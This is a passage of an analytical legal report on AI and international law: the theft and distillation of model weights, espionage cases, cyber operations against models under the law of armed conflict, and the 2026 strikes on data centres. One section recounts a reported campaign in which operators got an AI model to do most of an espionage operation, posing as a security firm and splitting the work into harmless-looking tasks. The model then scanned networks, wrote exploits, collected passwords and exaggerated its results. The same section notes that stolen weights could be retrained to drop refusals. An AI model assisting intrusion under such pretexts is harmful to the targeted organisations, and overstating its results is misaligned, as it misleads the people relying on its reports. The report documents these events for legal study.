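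The American and Chinese governments have argued about distillation mostly as a matter of intellectual property. At a meeting in Chengdu in July 2026, American officials warned that some distillation could amount to theft. An American official told Reuters that the Chinese side called distillation a standard technique but said it was open to acting against real theft. Neither side appears to have said where ordinary distillation ends and theft begins. Academics at Fudan University in Shanghai see the American accusations as part of a new round of technology controls.

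In April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models. That month a House committee advanced a bill that would require a public list of those responsible and let the president freeze their assets. Such sanctions are normally retorsion (unfriendly but lawful acts), so the United States can impose them without deciding whether distillation is espionage.

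### Employees who take secrets

The most fully documented theft from an American AI developer involved Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google. Between May 2022 and April 2023 he copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential information to his personal cloud account, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The pages described Google's AI chips and the software that makes thousands of them work together as one supercomputer, but did not contain a model's weights. While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese company and founded another, Zhisuan.

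In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage. Judge Vince Chhabria overturned the espionage convictions in August (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). He wrote that the evidence did not show that Ding "knew or intended" to benefit the Chinese government when he copied the files (quoted in Mint, *500 secret AI files and a China startup*). Prosecutors had pointed to Ding's application to a government talent programme in Shanghai, in which he promised to help China build up its computing power. But he applied in late 2023, months after he copied the files.

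Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison, and the Justice Department is appealing against the loss of the espionage counts. In a similar case, State B might find it just as hard to show that State A was behind the theft. State B would not need to show that the thief knew whom he was serving, since an intelligence service can use someone who doesn't know. But like the prosecutors, it would need evidence of a link to the government, and a thief's business plans may not supply it.

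In October, without waiting for the appeal, the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan and four other Chinese companies. It said Zhisuan had knowingly engaged in or benefited from "significant theft of trade secrets". China's commerce ministry called the sanctions egregious and said the country's progress in AI had nothing to do with stealing, according to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). The department's wording matches a 2022 law, the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act. The law covers theft that threatens American security or the economy, according to National Law Review's *What Every Multinational Should Know About… The First Use of Economic Sanctions*. It does not require proof of benefit to a foreign government, which was missing at Ding's trial.

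Suppose instead that State A's intelligence service pays one of the laboratory's engineers to plug in a drive and copy the weights. Most of the Tallinn experts thought that a state violates sovereignty if someone acting under its direction or control does this on another state's territory without that state's consent. On that view, although the loss is the same, State B has a better case against State A than if hackers had copied the file from abroad.

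Remote work makes this distinction hard to maintain, because a state can plant staff inside a company without sending them into the country. In June 2025 American prosecutors said that North Koreans had used false identities to get remote jobs at American companies, and that some had gained access to export-controlled data at a California defence contractor that develops AI-powered equipment. The workers were abroad, but accomplices in the United States kept the companies' laptops running for them.

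### When an AI system does most of the spying

In November 2025 Anthropic described an espionage campaign by a group it calls GTG-1002, which it believes with high confidence is sponsored by the Chinese state. The group's operators chose about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. They got Claude to help by telling it that it worked for a security firm testing its clients' defences, and by splitting the work into small tasks that each looked harmless on its own.

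Claude then scanned the targets' networks, found weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data by value. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work. The campaign succeeded against only a few targets. Claude exaggerated its results, sometimes claiming to have found working passwords when they didn't work, or presenting public information as secret. Some security researchers criticised Anthropic for publishing too little technical detail for others to check its account.

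Automation does not seem to change the legal category. The operators decided whom to spy on and approved the important steps, such as moving from scanning a network to breaking into it and choosing which data to take. If they were working for China, the campaign was Chinese espionage, just as it would have been if junior hackers had done Claude's part.

Automation could still make unlawful methods more likely, because an AI agent that works through dozens of networks with little supervision may crash a server or delete a file that its operators only wanted to read. An intelligence service that can spy on 30 organisations at once will also take more secrets, but Rule 32 sets no limit on quantity, so lawful intrusions do not become unlawful because there are many of them.

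Anthropic ended GTG-1002's access to Claude by banning its accounts. A ban would not have worked if the group had stolen the weights and run Claude on its own computers. The group could also have retrained its copy to stop refusing harmful requests, and then it would not have needed its story about the security firm.

### Does a stolen model belong in a graver class?

A thief usually learns from stolen secrets how to do something. In 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb, but the Soviets still had to make the plutonium and did not test a bomb until 1949. Stolen weights are a finished product, so State A could be using the model within days if it has enough chips for inference. If the model is good at finding flaws in software, State A could use it against the country that built it.

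There is a serious argument for treating the theft of a powerful model as graver than ordinary espionage. The laboratory loses only its exclusive use of the weights, but exclusivity may be most of what makes a military model valuable. By copying the weights, State A could erase within hours a lead that State B spent years building.

The main objection is that the law on the use of force classifies an act by the harm it does, not by what the thief may later gain. If State A later uses the stolen model to wreck State B's power grid, that is a separate act, and State B may then be able to respond with force. In *Nicaragua*, the International Court of Justice said that no general rule limits how heavily a state may arm itself. If State A may build a model as dangerous as State B's, it is hard to argue that merely possessing one is an act of force against State B.

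Someone who classes the theft as graver than espionage could reply that later use of the stolen model is a consequence of the theft. Australia, for example, counts an operation's "reasonably expected direct and indirect consequences", as Schmitt and Pakkam note. The reply is strongest if State A steals the model days before an invasion, but then the coming invasion gives State B a much better reason to act in self-defence than the theft does.

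States have not treated the theft of other digital weapons as force. In April 2017 an unidentified group called the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools that experts widely attributed to the US National Security Agency, and two months later the NotPetya attackers used one of them. No government seems to have called the theft a use of force. In another case, a former manager at an American defence contractor sold similar tools, meant only for the United States and its allies, to a Russian broker. Like weights, these tools were ready to use, and their owner kept its copies. The American government responded with a criminal case and sanctions, including, in February 2026, the first under the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, a law on trade secrets.

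The theft of highly sensitive military secrets has not been placed in a more serious legal category either. In 2016 intruders infected 3,200 South Korean military computers, including the defence minister's. South Korea blamed North Korea, which denied responsibility. A lawmaker later said that the stolen files included wartime plans to kill the North's leader. *A Case Study of the 2016 Korean Cyber Command Compromise* (Park, Park and James, 2017) concluded that the theft could not be an armed attack under the first Tallinn Manual.

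The objection is weaker when the theft itself damages the victim's defences. Suppose State B uses the model to detect incoming missiles. With its own copy, State A can privately test millions of disguises until it finds one that the model misses. State B still has the model but can no longer rely on it, like a state whose launch codes have been stolen. State B suffers this harm before any missile is launched, so the law could take it into account without counting State A's later gain. The few Tallinn experts who used the example of launch codes would probably call the theft a violation of sovereignty, which would justify countermeasures.

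For other models, governments could extend the 2015 pledge to cover theft for military purposes. But this would restrict the spying that governments value most, and states that hope to copy a rival's best model have little reason to agree.

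## Does the law of armed conflict cover a cyber operation against a model?

Peacetime law does little to stop State A from copying or secretly corrupting a model in State B. The law of armed conflict has stricter rules, including a ban on attacking civilian objects. These rules cover a cyber operation only if an armed conflict exists, and most of them apply only if the operation counts as an attack. If the operation changes only data, whether they apply may also depend on whether data is an "object".

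### When does an armed conflict exist?

Courts generally decide whether an armed conflict exists using a test from a 1995 decision by the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, in the case of Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb accused of war crimes. The appeals judges held that an armed conflict exists "whenever there is a resort to armed force between States". Within a single state, they required "protracted armed violence" involving at least one organised armed group.

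On the prevailing view, the threshold for an armed conflict between states is low. The ICRC's 1952 commentary on the Geneva Conventions argued that it makes no difference how long the fighting lasts or how many people die. In the earlier example, State A caused a fire that killed two technicians in State B's laboratory. That fire could start an armed conflict even if it was too small to be an armed attack. The law of armed conflict might then apply even though State B had no right to respond with force.

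Prosecutors at the International Criminal Court (ICC) believe that cyber operations alone can start an armed conflict, depending on whether they are attacks in the sense of the law of armed conflict, according to the Office of the Prosecutor's *Draft Policy on Cyber-Enabled Crimes under the Rome Statute* (2025). The Tallinn experts also thought this possible in principle, but they disagreed about whether the damage at Natanz was enough. A commenter on ICC Forum, an online forum for legal debate, doubts that an operation affecting only computer systems would qualify under current law.

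If the prosecutors are right, a government that defines "attack" broadly enough to cover disabling any server, in order to protect civilians in wartime, might then have to accept that disabling a server in peacetime starts an armed conflict. It could avoid this by treating what counts as an attack and what starts an armed conflict as separate questions, since the Tadić test refers to armed force and not to attacks.

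The threshold for an armed conflict is much higher when a government is fighting a group of hackers rather than another state. The group would have to be organised and the violence intense. A gang that spent months deleting companies' models would almost certainly remain a matter for the police.

Often a war is already under way, as it was when drones struck the Gulf data centres. Even then, a cyber operation can be prosecuted as a war crime only if it is connected to the war. Under the prosecutors' draft, the conflict must have "played a substantial part" in the perpetrator's ability or decision to commit the crime, in the purpose of the crime, or in how it was committed. A ransomware gang that would have extorted the same laboratory in peacetime does not commit a war crime merely because its country is at war.

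### What makes a cyber operation an attack?

Article 49 of Additional Protocol I defines attacks as acts of violence, but lawyers widely accept that an act can count as violent because of its effects. Code is therefore a means of attack if its users can reasonably expect it to kill people or destroy things. Several states, including Norway and the United States, also count foreseeable indirect harm. CCDCOE gives the example of intensive-care patients who die because a cyber operation cut off their hospital's electricity.

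States disagree about whether a cyber operation that causes no physical harm counts as an attack. Biggio and Kastelic (2026), in *International Humanitarian Law and Cyber Operations*, a study for UNIDIR, found that 24 states mention the concept of attack in their published positions. Six of them broadly require physical harm, 12 also count some operations that cause none, and the other six do not elaborate or want more discussion.

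Israel is the clearest example of a state that requires physical damage. It does not consider "mere loss or impairment of functionality" enough. But cutting the power to a military airfield could be an attack if its forces expected an aircraft to crash as a result. The Czech Republic asks whether the effects are "comparable to those conducted by conventional means". Biggio and Kastelic group it with Israel, although the Czech wording is looser. It mentions injury and damage only as examples and does not say the damage must be physical.

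Other states consider an operation an attack if it stops the target from working. France does so if a system no longer provides its service, even temporarily, and the adversary has to act to restore it. Costa Rica includes any disabling of a computer, "temporary or permanent, reversible or not", and specifically mentions ransomware, but it excludes intrusion and the copying of data.

The widest definitions also cover harm to information or disruption of society. Germany includes harmful effects on information stored in a system. Pakistan's list covers attempts to delete or manipulate data that critical civilian infrastructure needs, and operations that undermine the confidentiality of such infrastructure, which could include some data theft. It also covers disinformation that spreads fear among civilians. But Pakistan says the law "must" outlaw these acts, so the list may be partly a proposal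 for new law.

Some positions, such as New Zealand's, are hard to classify. New Zealand refers to "physical damage, including loss of functionality, equivalent to that caused by a kinetic attack". CCDCOE lists New Zealand among the states that do not require physical damage. Biggio and Kastelic think the wording covers only permanent loss of function, and they put New Zealand in the narrower group.

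The American position is also unclear. In *US military legal doctrine and the emerging wartime cyber environment*, Bobenrieth and Watts (2024) infer from the Defense Department's manual on the law of war that operations with only temporary or reversible effects are not attacks. The manual gives no test for which cyber operations are attacks, although American doctrine calls for soldiers to "attack" the enemy's data. Bobenrieth and Watts also report that NATO left the question out of a recent joint publication because the allies could not agree.

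### Is data an object?

The law of armed conflict forbids attacks on civilian objects, and only an object can be a military objective. The legality of wiping a disk without physically damaging it may therefore depend on whether the files count as objects.

Most of the Tallinn experts thought data was not an object, because an object is something visible and tangible. Denmark, Israel and Chile take the same view. In CCDCOE's *Scenario 12*, an armed group erases a government registry's records on voting, taxes and social benefits. If data is not an object, the erasure does not breach the rule that protects civilian objects, unless it also has physical effects or disables the system.

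Finland, Germany, Norway and Romania extend the protection of civilian objects to civilian data. The ICRC finds it hard to reconcile the deletion of essential civilian data with the purpose of the law of armed conflict. Lindsay Freeman of Berkeley's Human Rights Center points out in the Lieber Institute's *Ukraine Symposium* that the narrow view, which excludes data, protects a medical file on paper but not the same file on a computer.

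Treating data as an object does not prohibit attacks on military data or the copying of civilian data. It may also forbid too much, because replacing the contents of a news agency's website would count as an attack on a civilian object, even though armies have long spread propaganda to enemy civilians. CCDCOE suggests that states' long-standing practice may have created an exception for psychological operations.

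The ICRC's emphasis on essential data avoids some of this difficulty, but could leave many models unprotected. Its examples of such data include medical records, bank accounts and companies' client files. A model that helps hospitals choose treatments might be essential in the same sense, but a model that writes advertisements probably would not be.

Biggio and Kastelic found only 11 governments that had addressed whether data is an object. Seven treat it as one in some form, two do not, and two want further discussion.

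### UNIDIR's two data-centre scenarios

Biggio and Kastelic test these readings on an imaginary wartime operation. A state's armed forces plan to infect a power grid's control system with malware that wipes data. The grid supplies two data centres. One runs the enemy's simulations of weapons and battles, and the other holds civilian applications and social security records.

In one version, the planners expect the malware to cause power failures and fires in both buildings. Everyone would call this an attack, but the losses the planners must count depend on whether data is an object. In either case, they weigh the expected damage to civilian buildings and equipment, and any casualties, against the military advantage. If data is an object, they must also count the social security records that would burn with the servers. They might then have to cancel the operation because of those records,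 even though the civilian building would be cheap to replace.

In the other version, the malware is expected to erase data without physically damaging anything. A state that counts an operation as an attack only if it causes physical damage, and does not regard data as an object, would say this is not an attack. Its commanders would not have to weigh the lost data against the military gain. They would still owe civilians "constant care" under Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, but lawyers disagree about what that requires. Britain applies the duty even to troop movements, while some scholars confine it to attacks. The United States is not a party to the Protocol, and its manual barely discusses the duty.

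A state that takes the broader view of both attack and data would have to aim the malware at the military data and count the expected civilian losses. If the malware would spread uncontrollably from the military files to the social security records, releasing it would be unlawful. Under the broader view, commanders may also have to erase the simulations instead of burning down the building where both would give much the same advantage, because erasing them endangers civilians less.

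Biggio and Kastelic probably draw the contrast too sharply. For the version without physical damage, they conclude that under the narrow reading the operation is not subject to the rule of distinction, which requires armies to distinguish civilian from military targets. But earlier in the study they say that the rule covers military operations below the level of an attack. Article 48 of the Protocol supports the earlier statement, because it requires the parties to direct their "operations" only against military objectives.

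Read literally, Article 48 would bar an army from deliberately targeting the civilian data centre, even if the operation did no physical damage. It would restrict the army less if civilian records were erased accidentally in an operation against the military centre. But not everyone accepts that this part of Article 48 binds states outside the Protocol. The American manual allows operations against civilians that fall short of an attack when they are militarily necessary.

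### Deleting, encrypting or blocking a model

Suppose State A and State B are at war, and State A's military hackers target a laboratory that does no military work. Whether their operation counts as an "attack" depends on what they do and which reading of that term applies.

| Operation | If an attack requires physical damage | If loss of function is enough | Does it matter whether data is an object? |
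|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the only copy of an unreleased model's weights | Not an attack | Doubtful | Yes, it could make the deletion an attack |
| Encrypt the weights of a model in use and demand a ransom | Not an attack | Attack | Perhaps, if encryption counts as damage to data |
| Block hospitals' access to a deployed model | Attack only if death, injury or physical damage is expected | Probably an attack | No, because the data is unchanged |

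Deleting the model does the laboratory the most lasting harm, but it fits the definitions of an attack poorly. The servers still work and could run another model within the hour. Nobody was using the unreleased model, so no service has stopped, and even the French test may not be met. Germany could more easily call the deletion an attack because its definition covers harm to stored information. Every state would have called it an attack if State A had destroyed the storage equipment with a missile.

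Encryption is easier to classify if the model was in use. Costa Rica expressly regards encrypting data through ransomware as an attack, and encryption would also meet the French test because the laboratory would have to restore its service. The American manual suggests that it is not an attack, at least if State A can and will hand over the key. The demand for money does not change the answer, because the definition of attack depends on the operation's effects, not its motive.

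If State A blocks the hospitals' access, whether the operation is an attack depends heavily on what the hospitals use the model for. Israel would not regard it as an attack if doctors only had to write their own discharge letters. If the model sets drug doses and State A can foresee that patients will die without it, the operation is an attack even on the narrow reading. Japan specifically says the law may forbid causing medical institutions to lose functionality.

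The method of blocking can also affect whether the operation counts as an attack. If State A floods the model with requests and service returns as soon as the flood stops, the laboratory may not need to repair anything. France might then say that there was no attack, whereas Costa Rica counts temporary disabling as an attack even if no repair is needed.

The parties to a conflict must also respect and protect hospitals and other medical units, whether or not an operation against them counts as an attack. Lawyers generally take this duty to forbid serious interference with the units' work. *Tallinn Manual 2.0* extends the protection to computers and data that form an "integral part" of a medical unit's operations. A model that a hospital runs for diagnosis would probably qualify. It is less clear whether a general-purpose model would qualify if it runs in a commercial data centre and hospitals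 are only some of its users.

Even if any of these operations counted as an attack, it would not automatically be unlawful. If State B's army relied on the same model, the model or its servers might be a military objective, and State A would then have to weigh the expected harm to patients and other civilians.

### Destroying and seizing property

Bobenrieth, a US Army lawyer, and Watts argue that the debate about attacks has drawn attention away from an older rule. The Hague Regulations of 1907 forbid destroying or seizing enemy property unless the necessities of war "imperatively" demand it. Convenience does not meet this standard, which may require that no other option would bring a similar military advantage. In 2016 the United States said that the rule applies to cyber operations that destroy or seize enemy property but are not attacks.

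Bobenrieth and Watts distinguish destruction from attack by who controls the property. An attack is meant to deprive the enemy of control over something. Destruction under this rule usually concerns property that an army already controls, such as an abandoned factory behind its own lines. Seizure means taking control of property, usually to the exclusion of others, without necessarily becoming its owner.

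Hackers can sometimes gain similar control. If State A's hackers took over the laboratory's administrator accounts and locked its engineers out, they would have exclusive use of the weights. Deleting the file would then look like destruction, and encrypting it like seizure. Bobenrieth and Watts think temporarily denying the enemy access to its digital property could also be a seizure, so the rule might even cover the blocked hospital model. Copying the weights without disturbing the original would not be a seizure, because the laboratory could still use them.

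It remains unclear whether weights are "property". The American manual does not explain how the term applies to intangible things. A state that denies that data is an "object" could still accept that weights are property, since companies own, license and sell them. But it could also argue that the governments that adopted the rule in 1907 meant only physical goods, much as the Tallinn experts relied on the ordinary meaning of "object".

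If the rule covers weights, State A would find it very hard to justify deleting a commercial chatbot. The rule is still weaker in one respect than the ban on attacking civilian objects, because the Hague Regulations allow an army to destroy civilian property in cases of imperative necessity, and the ban has no such exception.

Pillage, which means taking property for private or personal use, is forbidden outright. *Cyber Pillage* (2020) argues that the ban can apply to cyber operations. An officer who personally kept the ransom the laboratory paid might be guilty of pillage. An officer who copied the weights to sell them would be harder to convict at the ICC, because its definition of pillage requires intent to deprive the owner of the property.

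### How prosecutors at the International Criminal Court approach cyber operations

The ICC's prosecutors issued their final policy on cyber-enabled crimes on 3 December 2025. According to the American Society of International Law, the policy affirms that people can commit any crime within the Court's jurisdiction wholly or partly by cyber means. *Securing justice for cyber-enabled international crimes* (Wilmshurst, Moynihan and van Benthem, 2026) describes the underlying principle as technology-neutral, since a crime is a crime "whether committed using a gun or a computer".

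The prosecutors have been more cautious. Their draft took no position on whether an operation without physical harm can be an attack or whether data is an object, according to an article in Lawfare. The Court's case law does not settle these questions either. Its appeals judges wrote four separate opinions when they considered the meaning of "attack" in the case of the Congolese militia leader Bosco Ntaganda. In March 2023, Berkeley's Human Rights Center asked the prosecutor to charge five Russian cyber operations against Ukrainian infrastructure as war crimes, and urged the Court to accept that loss of function is enough, even without physical harm.

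If the Court treated the deletion of civilian weights as an attack, the hacker could be guilty even if the laboratory had a backup. According to the prosecutors' draft, the crime of directing an attack against civilian objects is complete when the attack is launched, even if it causes no damage.

The Court's jurisdiction would be a bigger obstacle. It normally covers only crimes committed on a member state's territory or by a member state's nationals, and neither the United States nor China is a member. Prosecutors would have a stronger claim to jurisdiction if State A erased weights stored on a server in France or Japan, which are both members. They do not expect to claim jurisdiction merely because malware passed through a member state's cables.

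Where the ICC has jurisdiction, prosecutors could avoid the dispute over "attack" by relying on the rule that Bobenrieth and Watts discuss, because the ICC's Statute separately makes it a war crime to destroy or seize the enemy's property without imperative necessity. They would have to persuade the judges that a model's weights are property, but not that deleting them was an attack.

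## Is a data centre that trains or runs AI a lawful target in war?

Bombing a data centre during an armed conflict is an attack under every state's definition, so disputes over whether lost function or deleted data counts as an attack matter less here than for hacking. The main question is whether the building was a military objective. That question was largely theoretical for commercial data centres until March 2026. Since then, Iran, Russia and Ukraine have bombed them.

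### The strikes of 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February, and Iran fired drones and missiles at neighbouring states the same day. On 1 March, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates. Another drone damaged a third centre, in Bahrain, but it reportedly only landed nearby, according to *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, a March legal analysis published by Just Security. If Iran was aiming at something else, the legal question is whether the expected damage to the centre was excessive, not whether the centre was a lawful target.

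Fire, power cuts and water from the fire-suppression systems damaged the equipment. Amazon divides each region into zones so that the others can take over if one fails. Abuwasel reports that the strikes crippled two of the three Emirati zones at once, which defeated this safeguard, and that three large banks had outages. According to Mint's *Why are data centres modern wartime targets?*, Amazon said in its September statement on the two facilities it still couldn't restore that most customers had resumed work elsewhere from backups or surviving copies. Data stored only at those two facilities remained inaccessible.

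Iranian state television said the Revolutionary Guard had struck "to identify the role of these centres" in supporting the enemy's military and intelligence activities. State media also argued that the US military was using AI hosted by Amazon, including Anthropic's Claude, for intelligence analysis and war simulations. According to SMEX, a digital rights group, Iran's Tasnim news agency said ten days after the strikes that American companies that had supplied technology to Israel's military were legitimate targets. Tom's Hardware's *Russia bombs Ukrainian data centers in latest escalation* reports that Iran also threatened OpenAI's Stargate data centre in Abu Dhabi and the regional offices of 18 American technology companies, including Nvidia and Google.

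On 11 March a strike, presumably Israeli or American, hit a Tehran data centre linked to Bank Sepah. According to CSIS's *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare*, the centre held salary data for the Revolutionary Guard.

Russia began a similar campaign on 23 September, when it hit a data centre in Kyiv and disrupted internet access for about 100,000 households. Tom's Hardware reports that a drone strike on a centre in the city's business district killed four people. Russia said that Ukrainian military intelligence used the site. The Russian state news agency Sputnik reports in *Russia Strikes Data Centers to Cripple Digital Backbone of Ukraine’s Military Command* (2026) that on 29 September Russia's Defence Ministry announced strikes on two more Kyiv centres, saying that they processed and transmitted data for the Ukrainian army.

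Ukraine retaliated in October. "We always respond in kind," President Volodymyr Zelensky said after the first strike. Kyiv Independent's *Why Russia's war on Ukraine's data centers could backfire on Moscow* lists five strikes between 8 and 18 October. Three hit data centres of Yandex, Russia's largest search company. The other two hit a centre that Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, was still building in Balakovo and one belonging to the social network VK. Yandex's traffic fell by 94%, according to CNA's *Ukraine’s drone strikes on Russian data centres*, and users had trouble with email, navigation and payments. The Yandex sites also housed three supercomputers with Nvidia A100 chips, which sanctions make hard for Russia to replace.

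### The two conditions for a military objective

Article 52(2) of Additional Protocol I sets two conditions for an object to be a military objective. The object must make an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and destroying it must offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. Iran, Israel and the United States are not parties to the Protocol, but states generally accept this definition as customary law.

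Anything that fails either condition is a civilian object, and the law has no category in between. The term "dual-use object" merely describes a building that serves both soldiers and civilians. If such a building meets both conditions, it is a military objective despite its civilian users.

An army's own data centre may qualify as a military objective by its nature, and one inside a military base may qualify by its location. For commercial centres, the important criteria are use (what the object does now) and purpose (what its owner or the enemy intends to do with it later). Just Security gives storing and processing military intelligence, supporting operational planning and powering military AI as obvious examples of an effective contribution. A centre that only stored personnel files on park rangers employed by the US Army's engineering corps would make no such contribution.

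The contribution doesn't have to be large, but experts disagree about how close it must be to the fighting. The US Defense Department's manual says it need not be "direct" or "proximate", whereas an International Law Association study group required a "proximate nexus" with the fighting. The Bank Sepah strike could meet the first test but fail the second, because soldiers who go unpaid may eventually stop fighting, but a payroll file doesn't help them aim their weapons. The attacker would also have to show that the Guard couldn't pay its members from another copy of the file.

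Backups complicate the second condition. Suppose an army runs the same software in three data centres and an attacker destroys one. Just Security argues that the attacker still gains a definite advantage, though a limited one, which commanders then weigh against civilian harm. Lieber Institute's *Dual-Purpose Objects* (2026), by two law professors at the US military academy at West Point, suggests that with enough copies or substitutes there may be no definite advantage at all. On that view, the centre would still be a civilian object, and deliberately attacking it would be unlawful however few civilians were nearby. This second view seems to fit the treaty better when the copies take over instantly. But destroying one centre may still give the attacker a definite advantage if it leaves the army with too little computing power, or if the attacker plans to destroy the other two.

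### Doubt, contracts and past training

A commander must decide whether a building is a military objective before attacking it. An army may not bomb a building to find out what is inside, so the reason Iranian television gave for the Amazon strikes did not justify them.

Under the prevailing rule, a commander who doubts whether an object is civilian must presume that it is. The American manual rejected this presumption until 2023 but now accepts it. Commanders are rarely certain, and according to Just Security, how much doubt the law tolerates depends on the value of the target, the chance that the strike will work, and how much civilians would suffer if the commander were mistaken. A commander would therefore need better evidence to destroy a data centre that may hold a country's bank records than to destroy an isolated radio mast.

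A contract with an army is not enough to make a company's data centre a lawful target, as Iran's argument about Claude illustrates. Amazon won a share of the Pentagon's main cloud contract, and the American military reportedly used Claude during the war. But the contract doesn't show which of Amazon's data centres around the world the military uses. American rules normally require contractors to keep the Defense Department's data in the United States or on the department's own premises, unless an official authorises an exception.

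Iran could reply that an army in the Gulf would want computers nearby, because data takes time to travel. According to Just Security, this makes running AI a more plausible use of the Emirati centres than storage. But a signal through optical fibre takes only a little over a tenth of a second to travel from Dubai to Virginia and back. That delay might matter for steering a drone, but hardly for sorting through a day's intelligence reports. No public evidence shows that any army used the centres that Iran hit. If no army used them or was almost certain to, the strikes were unlawful attacks on civilian objects.

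The Lieber Institute post gives contracts more weight, arguing that a contract for the military use of particular equipment can be enough to show what the enemy intends to do with it. This is compatible with the analysis of the Amazon strikes if the contract names the building or the machines. The two disagree more over capability. The post says that computers with exceptional processing power might qualify as a possible substitute for military ones, even if no army is using them. Almost any large AI data centre could meet that description, since the chips that train a chatbot can also train a model to recognise tanks. The post warns against presuming that such centres are targetable, but if capability alone showed purpose, the presumption of civilian status would protect very few of them.

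Past training doesn't make a data centre a lawful target either. Suppose a company trained a model in 2025 and an army uses it in a war in 2026. By then the weights are on other machines, so destroying the original chips wouldn't take the model away from the army. The centre would become a military objective if the company used it during the war to retrain the model on battlefield images, because destroying the centre would then stop the updates.

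### Four data centres in the same war

Suppose that State A and State B are at war, and State A's air force is considering four data centres in State B.

The first data centre runs software that examines video from State B's drones and marks possible targets. This use makes an effective contribution to military action, and destroying the centre would slow State B's strikes, so it is a military objective unless State B has substitutes that remove the advantage of destroying it. If State B's army moves the software elsewhere and doesn't intend to return, the building becomes a civilian object again, and State A can't justify an attack with intelligence it knows is out of date.

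The second is training a general-purpose model that State B's army may later buy. An arms factory is a lawful target because its products go to the army, and a centre training a model that the army has ordered is in much the same position. But State B's army has not ordered this model. The training might fail, or the army might choose a competitor's model. Under the analysis in Just Security, a possible purchase is too speculative, so the centre is civilian. A contract giving the army use of the centre's machines next month would strengthen State A's case considerably.

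The third is under construction. It can't qualify by its use, because nobody is using it, so everything depends on its purpose. If State B's defence ministry is paying for it to run military simulations, State A may attack it before it opens, since the American manual says that the advantage "need not be immediate". But an advantage that will arise only in three years is hard to call definite when the war may be over by then. If a bank is building the centre for its customers, State A would need evidence of a military plan. Unfinished centres contain few people and little data, so attacking them usually does civilians the least harm, even though it is harder to prove that they are military objectives. (Whether a state may bomb an unfinished AI centre in peacetime depends on the law on the use of force.)

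The fourth centre serves only civilians and is a civilian object. Under the usual reading, its importance to State B's economy doesn't change that. The United States also allows attacks on what it calls war-sustaining objects, such as oil facilities whose revenue pays for the enemy's forces. Most other states and the ICRC reject this view. Even on the American view, State A would have to connect the centre to State B's ability to fight, and processing payments for shops would not be enough.

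The same reasoning applies to the companies that Iran threatened. The two conditions apply to objects rather than companies, so an army has to assess each building separately. An Nvidia sales office in Dubai doesn't become a military objective just because Israel's army once bought Nvidia's chips.

### Civilian servers in the same building

Modern armies collect more sensor data than they can process on their own computers, so they rent commercial ones. Opinio Juris' *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (2026) calls the result a "dual-use trap", because a data centre that supports hospitals may also run an army's targeting algorithms. If its military use makes the centre a military objective, that status normally covers the whole building. The attacker must still take feasible precautions to reduce civilian harm, and the rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be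 "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated".

States disagree about whether damage to the building's civilian servers counts as civilian harm. The United States and Israel regard an indivisible object as entirely military, so they don't count damage to its civilian parts. They still count harm to people inside and damage to other buildings. The ICRC and many lawyers would also count damage to any servers that the attacker can identify as purely civilian.

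Suppose a data centre in State B holds 10,000 servers. State B's army rents 1,000 of them to run a model that identifies 100 targets a day. The other 9,000, worth 10,000 dollars each, serve a bank and an online shop. Six civilian technicians work there at night. State A can hit the building with a missile, which would kill the technicians and burn all the servers. The table shows what State A's commander would have to weigh, depending on how long the army would need to move its model elsewhere.

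| | Army needs 30 days to recover | Army recovers in two hours |
|---|---|---|
| Military advantage | Delays about 3,000 targets | Delays about eight targets |
| Civilian harm on the American view | Six deaths | Six deaths |
| Civilian harm on the ICRC's view | Six deaths and 90 million dollars' worth of servers | Six deaths and 90 million dollars' worth of servers |
| Probably excessive? | No, on either view | Yes, on either view |

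The law does not specify how many deaths a delay in targeting can justify, so these answers are judgements about what a reasonable commander would conclude. Three thousand targets is a large advantage in most wars. In the war with Iran, AI-assisted systems reportedly helped American forces identify and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in 24 hours (Buzatu, 2026, *Bombing Clouds*). Delaying eight targets by two hours would rarely justify killing six people.

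The two views lead to different results if nobody is in the building. On the American view, State A would have no civilian harm to weigh, so it could burn 9,000 civilian servers to delay eight targets, provided that such a small advantage was still definite. On the ICRC's view, the strike would probably be excessive. If data is an object, the loss of the bank's records would also count against the strike, at least if the bank had no other copy.

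Both views also count foreseeable deaths and injuries outside the building, including indirect ones. If State A knew that hospitals used the centre to check patients' prescriptions and had no substitute, it would have to count the likely deaths. Failed payments at the online shop are an inconvenience and don't count. Between these extremes the law is unsettled, because states haven't agreed on whether a prolonged loss of service counts as civilian damage if nobody is hurt.

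State A may not know that hospitals use the centre, since cloud companies rarely reveal what runs where. It has to assess only what it can reasonably foresee, but it can't avoid that duty by declining to investigate. Any commander planning to bomb a large commercial data centre should now expect banks and public services to depend on it.

The duty to take precautions may require State A to change its plan even if the strike would be proportionate. State A would have to hack the 1,000 military servers, or hit only the hall that contained them, if this was feasible and gave a similar military advantage. On the American view, it would have to take this precaution to spare the technicians but not to spare the civilian servers. Additional Protocol I also requires an effective advance warning of attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances don't permit one. A warning could save the technicians,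 but it would also give the army time to copy its model to another site. State A could argue that a useful warning would defeat the attack, although a few minutes' notice might give the six technicians time to leave without giving the army time to move its work.

### How Russia and Ukraine justify their strikes

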